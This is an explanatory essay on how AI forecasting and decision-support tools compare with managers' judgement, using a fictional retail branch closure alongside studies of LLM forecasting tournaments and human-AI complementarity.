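# Human judgement and AI decision support in management: what machines can provide and what managers must retain

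## What a management decision consists of and what AI systems add to it

A management decision commits an organisation to a course of action, such as setting a price, hiring someone or closing a shop. Managers have used computers to help with these decisions since the 1960s. Software that gives them data, forecasts, options or recommendations is called a decision support system, and for most of its history it worked on figures already in tables. Firms now also use large language models (LLMs). These AI models are trained on very large amounts of text, and they answer questions and write analysis in ordinary language. A manager can describe a problem to an LLM in a few sentences and get back a list of options, with a recommendation and reasons for it.

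Take an invented retail chain with a branch whose sales have fallen for two years. Its managers have to decide whether to close it.

### The phases of a decision

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, divided problem-solving into phases. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, quote his account of three of them. Intelligence, a word Simon borrowed from the military, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing possible courses of action and thinking them through, and choice is selecting one. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems*, list a fourth phase, review, in which people look back at what the decision led to.

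At the chain, intelligence begins when an area manager notices the falling sales and asks whether the fall is more than temporary. Design then produces the options, which should include more than closing the site or keeping it. The chain could also move to a smaller unit or ask the landlord for a lower rent. The directors choose, and a year later somebody compares the takings with the forecast. Simon warned that the phases seldom follow one another so neatly. To work out the lower-rent option, for instance, the chain needs to know whether the landlord has another tenant waiting, and finding that out is a small intelligence task with its own options and choices.

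Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), sets out what the classical economic model of choice requires of a decision maker. They must know every alternative, and know or be able to calculate the consequences of each. They must be certain how they value those consequences, now and in the future, and be able to compare different kinds of consequences on one consistent scale. No manager can do all this. People instead reason as well as their limited knowledge and powers of calculation allow, which Simon calls bounded rationality.

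In 1934–35, Herbert Simon studied how Milwaukee managed its playgrounds. Two officials agreed on the aims of the recreation programme but quarrelled constantly over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both, but nobody could measure what a dollar bought in either. The public works official saw a playground as green space in a crowded city, while the recreation official saw it as a place where adults helped children to play. Simon and Dearborn later found something similar among executives who read the same case about a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

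According to Simon, people search and "satisfice" instead of doing the classical calculation. They form an idea of how good an option they can hope for and search until they find one that meets that standard. With experience, the standard rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. The chain's managers might want any plan that gets the branch to break even within two years, and take the first that seems likely to do so.

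A machine that produces options with almost no effort clearly changes the search for alternatives, but it is less clear that it changes the rest of the decision. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that AI may relax some of the limits Simon described but leave others in place, including those on specifying objectives and evaluating evidence. In the Milwaukee case, for example, more analysis would have given each official more to say about his own idea of a playground, but they would still have had to agree on what playgrounds were for.

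### Structured and unstructured decisions

How much of a decision a computer can take over depends on how much of it people can write down as a procedure. Gorry and Morton built their framework on this point. They borrowed a distinction from Simon and renamed its two ends "structured" and "unstructured", with most decisions lying somewhere between. A structured decision is repetitive, and the organisation has a definite procedure for it. An unstructured decision has no such procedure, because the problem is new, too complex to pin down, or important enough to deserve its own treatment.

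Gorry and Morton's example of a fully structured decision is reordering stock. The problem is signalled when the count of an item falls to a set level, a formula gives the quantity to buy, and the system places the order, so intelligence, design and choice each have a rule. Gorry and Morton call a decision semi-structured when one or two of these phases lack a rule, and they expected the interactive computer terminals of their day to help most with such decisions.

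A decision's importance does not determine how structured it is. Gorry and Morton count siting a factory or warehouse as strategic planning, but they class it as largely structured because models of the distribution system are likely to settle it. They class the daily scheduling of jobs on machines as unstructured, because in 1971 nobody had a good model for it. Closing a branch is partly like siting a warehouse, since rent, wages and delivery costs can go into a model without much argument. But no rule generates the list of alternatives or settles what the chain owes to the people who work there.

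Unstructured decisions can also become structured over time. Well-paid middle managers once made the decisions about reordering stock, and their skill made a real difference to profits. By 1971, a formula for the economic order quantity, which balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding stock, did better on average than most people for standard items. Gorry and Morton expected more decisions to keep becoming structured. They thought managers would still be needed because for every problem solved there were ten more to turn to. That may be true, but they gave no figures to support it.

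### From information systems to language models and agents

Gorry and Morton wrote because they were disappointed with the "management information systems" on which companies had spent heavily between 1955 and 1970. Most of these systems did routine data processing and had little effect on how managers decided. Gorry and Morton thought most managers already had more information than they could use and needed better ways of making sense of it, so they considered the usual remedy of supplying more or fresher data mistaken.

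During the 1970s, researchers developed interactive systems that let managers query a database and try out models on problems that had no ready-made procedure. Versions for senior executives and for groups followed in the 1980s. United Airlines managed its gates at Chicago's O'Hare airport and at Stapleton in Denver with a system that Texas Instruments completed in 1987 and that is credited with significantly reducing delays. From about 1990, data warehouses, central stores of a company's records, gave such software far more data to analyse.

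Through all these changes, somebody still had to put the problem into the machine's terms. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) point out in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* that traditional decision support systems usually need structured inputs and rules fixed in advance, whereas an LLM can take a description in plain language and infer some of the missing context. This is much more convenient, but it makes it easier to leave the problem vaguely defined. Suppose a manager writes that a branch is "underperforming". An older system has no field for the word, so a person must first decide whether it means below budget or below the other branches. An LLM will generally answer even if nobody has decided. Ozturk Birim and colleagues warn that it may miss the ambiguity, confidently invent the missing details, or go along with a mistaken premise.

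Companies can now choose from three kinds of system, or combine them. The oldest is the statistical model, which forecasts from company data. Analysts give it past records of the chain's branches, including each branch's sales and rent and whether it recovered after a bad spell. The software finds patterns associated with recovery, applies them to the branch in question and estimates the probability that it will recover.

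An LLM adviser works from a description and any documents the manager attaches, and writes scenarios, options and recommendations. It can also give a probability, but however precise that number looks, it has no basis in the chain's own experience unless the LLM has run a calculation on the branch records.

An agent is software, now usually built on an LLM, that carries out decisions by working through the steps of a task someone has delegated to it. It could, for example, send notice to the landlord, reassign the stock and redraw the staff rota. Hill distinguishes three degrees of participation in a decision: a one-off request for a draft, a recurring advisory workflow, and an agent that executes a delegated sequence. His paper is theoretical and has no data on how firms use agents.

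Changing a software setting can be enough to turn an AI system from an adviser into an agent. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a classification or a score with a probability attached, in a form that other programs can act on directly. The company suggests that its customers set a threshold to determine when the software acts alone and when it passes a case to a person, so whoever sets the threshold also decides which cases a manager sees.

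Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model that put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours and helped engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Results on ordinary office work are more mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

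### Forecasts and value judgements

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, and later events can show whether it was right. A value judgement is a view of how much an outcome matters or what people owe one another, which a forecast cannot provide. The two are easy to confuse because a recommendation such as "close the branch" contains both.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) mathematically model a closely related split, between prediction and judgment. A decision maker picks an action x without knowing the state of the world, θ, and receives a payoff, u(x, θ), that depends on both. A prediction is a signal that revises the probabilities of the possible states, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff under the revised probabilities. Standard decision theory assumes that the function u is known, but Agrawal and colleagues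 drop this assumption. In their model, someone must work out what each action would be worth in each state, which takes time and effort. They call this work judgment. In their example, software can estimate the probability that a card payment is fraudulent, but the bank must also know how costly it is to refuse an honest customer and how costly it is to pay a thief.

The branch puts the split into numbers. Suppose that keeping it open gains the chain 600,000 if trade recovers and loses 400,000 if it does not, both measured against closing, so that closing counts as zero. Write G for the gain, L for the loss and p for the probability of recovery. The expected value of keeping the branch open, meaning the average result over many such cases, is

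pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, and so the chain should keep the branch open if

p > L / (G + L)

With these figures the threshold is 400,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.40. Suppose the statistical model forecasts a 0.35 probability of recovery. The possible gain contributes 0.35 × 600,000 = 210,000 and the possible loss 0.65 × 400,000 = 260,000, so staying open has an expected loss of 50,000 and the chain should close the branch.

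The forecasting model supplied only the 0.35. The threshold came from G and L, so it can change while the forecast stays the same. If the landlord agreed to a shorter lease that cut the loss to 300,000, the threshold would drop to 0.33, and the same forecast would favour staying open, by an expected 15,000. Giving moral weight to the jobs at the branch would also change the threshold.

Simon remarked that decision makers can look for the best solution in a simplified world or a satisfactory one in a more realistic world, and that neither approach is better in general. The threshold rule takes the first approach: it allows only two actions and two outcomes, and it values a gamble the same as a certain payoff equal to the gamble's average. A chain that could not survive a loss of 400,000 would have good reason to require a probability well above 0.40.

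G and L involve forecasts as well as values. The 600,000 is an estimate of future takings, which accountants can check afterwards. The value judgement lies in choosing money as the measure and in deciding how much weight to give whatever it leaves out. Agrawal and colleagues use "judgment" for both the estimating and the valuing, so their term is broader than value judgement, and a machine could presumably do some of what it covers.

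The model by Agrawal and colleagues shows something the branch arithmetic doesn't: a forecast can be worthless to a person who hasn't worked out the payoffs. For example, a manager may have to choose between playing safe and taking a risk without knowing in which states the risk would pay off. If she puts the chance that it pays off at v in every state, even a perfect forecast of the state doesn't help her choose. (The condition for playing safe in their model has the same algebra as the branch threshold, but v expresses ignorance about payoffs, while p is a forecast of trade.) Once she can work out the payoffs, the forecast becomes useful. They conclude that prediction and judgment are complements, each raising the value of the other, as long as judgment is not too difficult.

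They also assume that only people can exercise judgment, because when they wrote, an AI could infer people's utility functions only in rudimentary experiments in closed environments. An earlier paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), tied judgment to decisions whose objective nobody can describe in code. LLMs make the assumption somewhat harder to defend, because nobody has to code the objective for them. A manager who asks one how much the chain should care about a town losing its last grocer will get a reasoned answer, with a figure if she wants one.

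Whether that answer counts as judgement depends partly on what the word means, and Hill's paper on Jev offers more precise terms. Prediction concerns what is likely to happen, and evaluation concerns how a case does against some criterion. Organisational judgement settles which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation happens when someone entitled to commit the organisation does so. Hill's point is that one of these activities can come to need fewer resources without the others doing so. An LLM could score every branch in the chain against twenty criteria in an afternoon, but the directors would still have to decide whether those were the right criteria. Authorisation need not happen case by case. The chain could adopt a policy of closing any branch with a forecast below 0.40, and directors would then no longer approve individual closures.

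## Testing whether the machine forecasts better than the managers

A policy of closing every branch with a forecast below 0.40 depends on the quality of the forecasts. The retail chain's statistical model puts the struggling branch's chance of recovery at 0.35. An area manager who visits every month might put it at 0.60, in which case the chain should keep the branch open. The outcome at this one branch can't show the directors whether the model or the manager forecasts better, because a branch with a 0.35 chance may well recover. They need to compare a series of forecasts from both with what happened.

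### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have made such comparisons for decades. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule weighs it. The studies covered questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. The professionals did clearly better than the rule in almost none of them.

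*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts often did as well as the formula, but did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. The gap looks larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) found that combining candidates' scores by formula improved predictions of job performance by more than half, compared with experts who combined them by judgement.

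Part of the formula's advantage is plain consistency. People weigh the same evidence differently on different days. Suppose the area manager rates branches partly by a steady sense of what matters and partly by passing mood, which has nothing to do with how the branches turn out. Let r be the correlation between her steady sense and the results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and let R be the share of the variation in her ratings that is steady. Her actual ratings then have a correlation with the results of

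r × √R

If r is 0.50 and R is 0.64, she achieves 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40. A formula that applied her own weights identically every time would achieve 0.50 using only information she already has. Lewis Goldberg demonstrated this in 1970 by fitting formulas to the diagnoses of 29 clinical psychologists. The formulas were usually more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

LLMs don't automatically have this advantage, because their choices can depend on the order in which options are presented. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had LLMs pick the more promising of two business models, then swapped the order and asked again. On their first set of business models, GPT-4 Turbo was the most consistent, making the same choice both times in 80.9% of cases, while Claude 2 with a basic prompt did so in 42.2%, according to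 the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*. Tests of an LLM therefore need to present the options in both orders and pool the answers.

### The venture tournament

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, compared how well LLMs and managers forecast events that had not happened yet. They used 30 live technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to proposed products. All were American, had funding goals of at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended.

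GPT-5 turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Nineteen LLMs then compared the summaries in pairs and picked the project they predicted would raise more. Each model compared all 435 possible pairs of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons a project won determined its rank.

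Together, 346 managers from the survey site Prolific covered the same 870 comparisons, each making three, and Csaszar and colleagues combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors also ranked all 30 projects, on paper and on camera, without software. They were MBA students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting. Everyone finished between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still open, and the researchers publicly archived the forecasts before the results came in.

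A smaller ranking shows how the scoring works. Suppose the chain forecasts that five branches will finish the year in the order A, B, C, D, E, from highest sales to lowest, and they finish B, A, C, E, D. Five branches make ten pairs. The forecast has A and B the wrong way round, and D and E, so it gets 8 of the 10 pairs right. Spearman's rank correlation, the main measure in the tournament, uses the distance d between each branch's forecast place and its actual place:

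ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The forecast ranks four branches one place too high or too low and ranks C correctly, so Σd² is 4. With n = 5, ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect forecast scores 1, a random one about 0 and a fully reversed one −1.

The two measures can disagree because the correlation squares the misses, which gives large ones more weight. If the branches had finished C, A, B, D, E, the same forecast would again have had 8 pairs right, but the correlation would have dropped to 0.7 because C was two places out. Neither score would be strong evidence with so few branches. Of the 120 possible orders of five branches, 14 get at least 8 pairs right, so somebody guessing at random would do this well about 12% of the time.

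The table gives the tournament's results for the best model and the human forecasters. The last column compares the money raised by each forecaster's five highest-ranked projects with the total for the five projects that raised the most.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
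| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could easily be luck, so on this measure neither the managers nor the weakest investor demonstrably beat guessing. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the comparison slightly favours the models because it sets the best of nineteen against the best of three people. The paper's introduction gives the best investor "roughly 60%" of pairs, and Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament* repeats this as three in five, but the detailed results give 67%.

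The managers could score 85% despite their poor correlation because two products, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised about $911,000 between them, or 78% of the top-five total. Any forecaster who scored over 83% must have had both in their top five. The managers identified these two big winners but ranked the rest badly, which matters much less to someone choosing five investments than to someone who needs the whole list in order. Because the measure depends so heavily on two products, a high score is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

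Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's. The combined ranking scored 0.67, worse than Gemini's alone. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which a machine forecasts much better than people and a human check at the end can make its forecasts worse. But they combined finished rankings, so the result does not cover managers who use a model while still forming their own forecasts.

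The researchers then repeated the test, with models only, on 26 other projects. GPT-5 on its high-effort setting scored 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.63, but GPT-5 mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Part of the fall may have come from a harder set of projects, many of which raised almost nothing. Still, a firm that had picked GPT-5 mini based on the first test would have got worse forecasts than it expected. Common benchmarks were not a reliable guide either, since Anthropic's Claude models did well on them but finished near the bottom of the LLMs in the main tournament.

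The result may carry over only partly to a decision like the branch closure. The last of the 30 campaigns closed on 29 November, within a month of the forecasts, while the chain needs to look a year or more ahead. Money pledged on Kickstarter also doesn't guarantee business success, as a popular campaign can still lose money or never deliver. Finally, the public decided largely by looking at the campaign page, so a summary of that page held much of what drove the outcome. A summary of a branch's accounts would omit important information, such as whether the manager is about to resign.

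Giving everyone the same text made the contest fair, but it removed the advantages managers usually have over a machine, since they couldn't meet the founders, try the product or ask a question. The managers also judged only three pairs each, for $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus, so the study doesn't show how well any one of them forecasts in her own field. The machines' makers have since replaced the leading models in the tournament, so 0.74 reflects what was possible in late 2025.

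### Agreement with experts and a simulated company

Other studies of LLMs as judges of strategy have mostly compared them with experts instead of with results. Doshi and colleagues had LLMs evaluate 60 business models written by an AI and 60 from a competition. When they pooled the choices of several LLMs across many prompts and assigned roles, the scores correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts in both sets. Pooling therefore removed much of the inconsistency in single answers.

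Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, had GPT-3.5 score 138 business plans from a start-up competition. Three to five investors had already scored each plan, and the correlation between GPT-3.5's scores and the investors' average scores was 0.52. In a separate experiment, 250 evaluators with investing experience rated plans written by GPT-3.5 slightly higher than plans written by entrepreneurs, by 0.14 standard deviations.

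These results suggest that an LLM would pass many of the plans a competition's judges like, which would be useful for a cheap first sift. They do not show that the plans would succeed. In the tournament, one of the three investors ranked the projects no better than chance, and a machine that agreed with him perfectly would have done just as badly.

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, measured results, but in a simulated company. They had 34 AI models play a business-school game in which the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. The old battery brings in most of the revenue but will decline, while a new technology needs years of research money before it pays off. The player can lose the job for bad sales forecasts or repeated losses. They compared the 21 proprietary models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

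Several models from around early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the students' average. Newer models that did better on most other tests scored below it, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the winner of the venture tournament. These newer models earned good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new technology. Telling them to concentrate on the new technology helped only slightly. The same instruction made o3-mini perform much worse, because it neglected the old business and lost the job early.

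This is good evidence that a model's success at one business task does not transfer to another, but the ranking depends partly on a value judgement. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, but had not told the players which to pursue. GPT-5 would have looked strong on profit alone. The students also had an advantage because they were taking a course on how established firms miss new technologies.

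### The objection that strategy needs new theories

Some strategy scholars doubt that forecasting contests test what matters most. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that AI works from probabilities in past data, while people can reason from causal theories. A theory can lead someone to believe something the existing data do not support, a mismatch they call data-belief asymmetry. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1900 the record of powered flight consisted of failures, and anyone extrapolating from it would have predicted failure. The Wright brothers thought they knew what the earlier designs lacked, and built a wind tunnel to get the data they needed.

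The chain's area manager may believe that the branch would thrive as a repair workshop with a small shop attached. No branch has tried this, so the statistical model has no records of it to learn from. Its forecast of 0.35 applies to the branch as the chain now runs it, so it is not evidence against her plan.

The tournament answers part of the objection, because the best models ranked new products in roughly the right order. Learning from past data therefore does not prevent a system from forecasting new cases. But the founders had already supplied the idea, the design and the plan, and the models only had to estimate how the public would respond. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their results do not refute Felin and Holweg. They claim that AI is better at evaluating ventures under the conditions they tested.

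*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 journal issue on the subject, helps to place the result. It sorts strategic reasoning into four levels:

1. forecasting what will happen if present trends continue
2. estimating the effect of a familiar action
3. working out what an untried action would do, by analogy with other firms or industries
4. building a new causal model that makes a different future possible

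The tournament was a forecasting exercise, close to the first level. The repair workshop belongs at the third level if firms elsewhere have done something similar, and at the fourth if nobody has.

A weakness of Felin and Holweg's argument is that it uses a success, flight, as its example. Many people had wrong theories of flight, and many bold plans for failing shops are presumably wrong too. The directors still have to decide which manager's theory to back, which requires a forecast based on much less data. The contrast between imitative machines and inventive people also now looks too sharp. Csaszar and colleagues point to AI systems that design proteins and discover physical laws.

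Much of strategy, however, can't be checked the way a laboratory checks a protein. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. The chain can find out within a year whether a sales forecast was right, but it may take five years to learn whether the repair workshop was a good idea. By then so much else will have changed that people could still disagree. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that firms will adopt AI first where they can measure its performance, even if the hardest reasoning lies elsewhere. That seems likely. The risk is that a good record on sales forecasts may persuade directors to trust the same system on plans for which it has no record.

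### A test a firm can run

The chain can run its own version of the tournament. Suppose it has 60 branches. In January the statistical model, an LLM and the area managers each forecast the probability that every branch will meet its own sales budget by December, giving a separate figure for each branch. Somebody outside the contest stores the forecasts, the scoring rule and the exact version of each model where nobody can change them. The version matters because, as Allen and McDonald point out, suppliers update their chat applications without announcing it. Fixing the scoring rule beforehand prevents anyone from choosing a measure that favours one side after seeing the results.

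Testing the models on last year's branches avoids a year's wait but risks leakage, where information about the outcome gets into the forecast. The outcome may be in an LLM's training data, or the LLM may find it in a web search or an attached board paper. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine LLMs on predicting which start-up founders would succeed, and most beat the human benchmarks. That is encouraging, but researchers using past cases have to rule out that a model recognised some of the founders, a problem that does not arise with live cases.

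Changing names can help prevent a language model from recalling the test case. Allen and McDonald asked six models to explain the battery game and how to win it, and four could describe it in detail. After they replaced the names of the company and its technologies, none could give relevant advice. Leakage can also affect statistical models, though less obviously. If the branch records include the date the chain gave notice to the landlord, the software will appear to predict closures very well. Analysts should give the software only what the chain knew on the day of the forecast.

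Both sides should also work from the same information. If the managers see this month's takings and the model has only last month's, the test partly measures who had fresher data. But a test on equal information cannot show whether the area manager's visits improve her forecasts, which the chain would want to know before it stopped paying for them. The chain can ask her for two forecasts, one from the shared file alone and another using whatever else she knows as well. If the second is no better than the first, her local knowledge is not improving her forecasts, though it may still help in running the shops.

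Rank measures suit the first stage of scoring because a bad year for the whole chain lowers every branch's sales but need not change their order. The closure rule also needs accurate probabilities, because a model could rank all 60 branches perfectly and still give each a probability 0.2 too high, which would lift some failing branches over the 0.40 threshold. A simple check is whether about 35% of the cases with forecasts near 0.35 recovered. The Brier score measures the error in a single forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 for recovery and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.35 scores about 0.12 if the branch fails and 0.42 if it recovers, and a lower average is better.

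The hardest problem is that a decision can prevent the outcome that would test the forecast. Every Kickstarter campaign in the tournament ran to its end and published its total, but if the chain closes a branch, nobody will find out whether it would have recovered. Suppose the managers review 20 weak branches, keep the 14 they expect to recover and close the 6 they expect to fail. Nine of the 14 recover, so the managers were right about 9. The model was right about 10 of the same 14. It had also forecast that all 6 closed branches would recover, which nobody can now check.

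On the branches that stayed open, the model made 10 correct forecasts and the managers made 9. If k of the 6 closed branches would have recovered, the model is right on 10 + k of all 20 branches and the managers on 9 + (6 − k), or 15 − k. The managers win by 15 to 10 if none would have recovered, and the model wins by 16 to 9 if all would have. The model comes out ahead only if k is at least 3, and the chain has no record from which to determine whether it is.

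The surest remedy is to keep a randomly chosen sample of the doubtful branches open, so that neither the managers' forecasts nor the machine's determine which outcomes the chain sees. These branches may keep losing money, so the chain would limit the random selection to cases near the threshold, where the expected loss from a wrong choice is small. If even that is too expensive, the directors can calculate the score under both extremes, as above, and treat the contest as undecided if the winner changes.

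## Dividing the decision between machine and manager

Once the chain has tested its statistical model against its area managers, the directors must decide which parts of a decision to give to each. They could give the work to whichever forecasts better, but many firms would rather use both, hoping that each will catch the other's mistakes. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two working alone. It is less common in experiments than one might expect, and it depends heavily on how the work is divided.

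### Five arrangements

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe three ways to bring an AI system into a decision. An organisation can delegate the decision entirely to the AI, have people and the AI work in sequence, in either order, or aggregate their separate decisions, for instance by a vote. A manager can also decide without AI.

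| Arrangement | Example at the retail chain | What favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides | Reordering standard stock | Many similar cases, little time, mistakes that are cheap to reverse |
| Machine screens, manager chooses | The model picks 10 of 60 branches for review and the directors decide what to do about them | More cases than people can study, high stakes in the few that remain |
| Manager screens, machine ranks | Area managers propose sites for a new shop and the model ranks them by forecast sales | Local knowledge of what is feasible, and a result the chain can measure |
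| Both vote | The chain averages the model's sales forecast and the manager's | Separate judgements of similar accuracy |
| Manager decides alone | Whether to try the repair workshop | No past cases to learn from, important private knowledge |

Shrestha and colleagues compare people and AI on five factors: how precisely someone can specify the range of options, how easily people can interpret the decision, how many alternatives there are, how fast the decision has to be, and how far it can be replicated. Reordering stock suits a machine on nearly all of them. The chain makes thousands of such decisions a week and wants the same rule in every branch, and if it orders too much soap one week, it can order less the next. Closing a branch is different because the chain may never get the site back once it gives up the lease. Waiting a week for a director to study the case does little harm by comparison.

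When a decision must be made quickly but is hard to undo, the firm can split it, letting the machine take a temporary step and leaving the permanent one to a person. If stock starts going missing from a branch, software could hold back the next delivery of expensive goods within minutes, while a manager investigates before accusing anyone.

When machine and manager work in sequence, the second can't restore options the first removed. If the model sends the ten weakest branches for review and wrongly ranks a failing one eleventh, no director will see it. Reviewing a few of the other 50 at random would show how often this happens. If managers go first, the model can rank only the sites they thought of.

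Screening options spares managers from having to work out when to follow a machine's advice. According to Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, earlier systems for classification tasks spared experts this problem by controlling how much choice they had, and experts using these systems were more accurate than either the experts or the software alone. Straitouri and colleagues achieved the same kind of gain in sequences of decisions, with an AI agent that narrows down the actions a person can take.

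### When a combination beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on complementarity. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing the combination with whichever did better alone.

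Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combination of person and AI scored below the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a difference of 2.3 points. But the combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). A firm that checks only whether its staff do better with the AI than without it will therefore often report a success, even where the AI alone would have done better.

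The average combines two very different results. The combination outperformed both people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One team of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, keeping the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answers reached 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

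If the area manager forecasts less accurately than the model, asking her to check every forecast will probably make the forecasts worse. But which of them is more accurate may vary by branch. She might do worse than the model for city branches but better for those in seaside towns, where trade depends on things the records omit. The chain could then have her forecast for the seaside branches and use the model for the rest.

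The 2024 analysis also found that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but slightly better when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work usually contains routine parts that a machine can fill in, while in most of the decision experiments person and machine each made the whole decision. In a closure, choosing whether to close would count as a decision, and drafting the letter to staff as creation.

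These experiments ended in mid-2023, and most of them used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results. By late October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on far less evidence. When the researchers left out eight outlying experiments, the gap shrank to −0.20.

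The later analysis also found better joint results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance. Thomas Malone, who co-wrote that analysis, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people and AI should each do the part of the work they do better than the other. His co-author Michelle Vaccaro said that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommended randomised experiments that compare people, AI and the combination.

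The experiments may understate what people and AI can achieve together because participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in conditions without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

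The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may help mainly when people can find out whether the answer it supported was correct. But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and no study had assigned feedback at random. Managers find out how their decisions went, but often a year later, when many other things have affected the result. Berger and colleagues note that delayed and noisy feedback makes learning harder.

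*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which combining people and AI did produce the best results. A formula recommended how much stock to order, an LLM worked from that recommendation, and people made the final decision. This combination averaged a score of 0.534 over three test scenarios, about 10% higher than the 0.484 averaged by the better of the two alternatives, people with only the formula or the LLM with no people. Three scenarios are not many, but the result suggests that people may improve even stock reordering, Gorry and Morton's example of a fully structured decision.

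### Combining separate judgements

In most experiments so far, people saw the machine's answer before giving their own. A firm can instead collect the two judgements separately and combine them by a rule, so nobody has to decide which one to trust.

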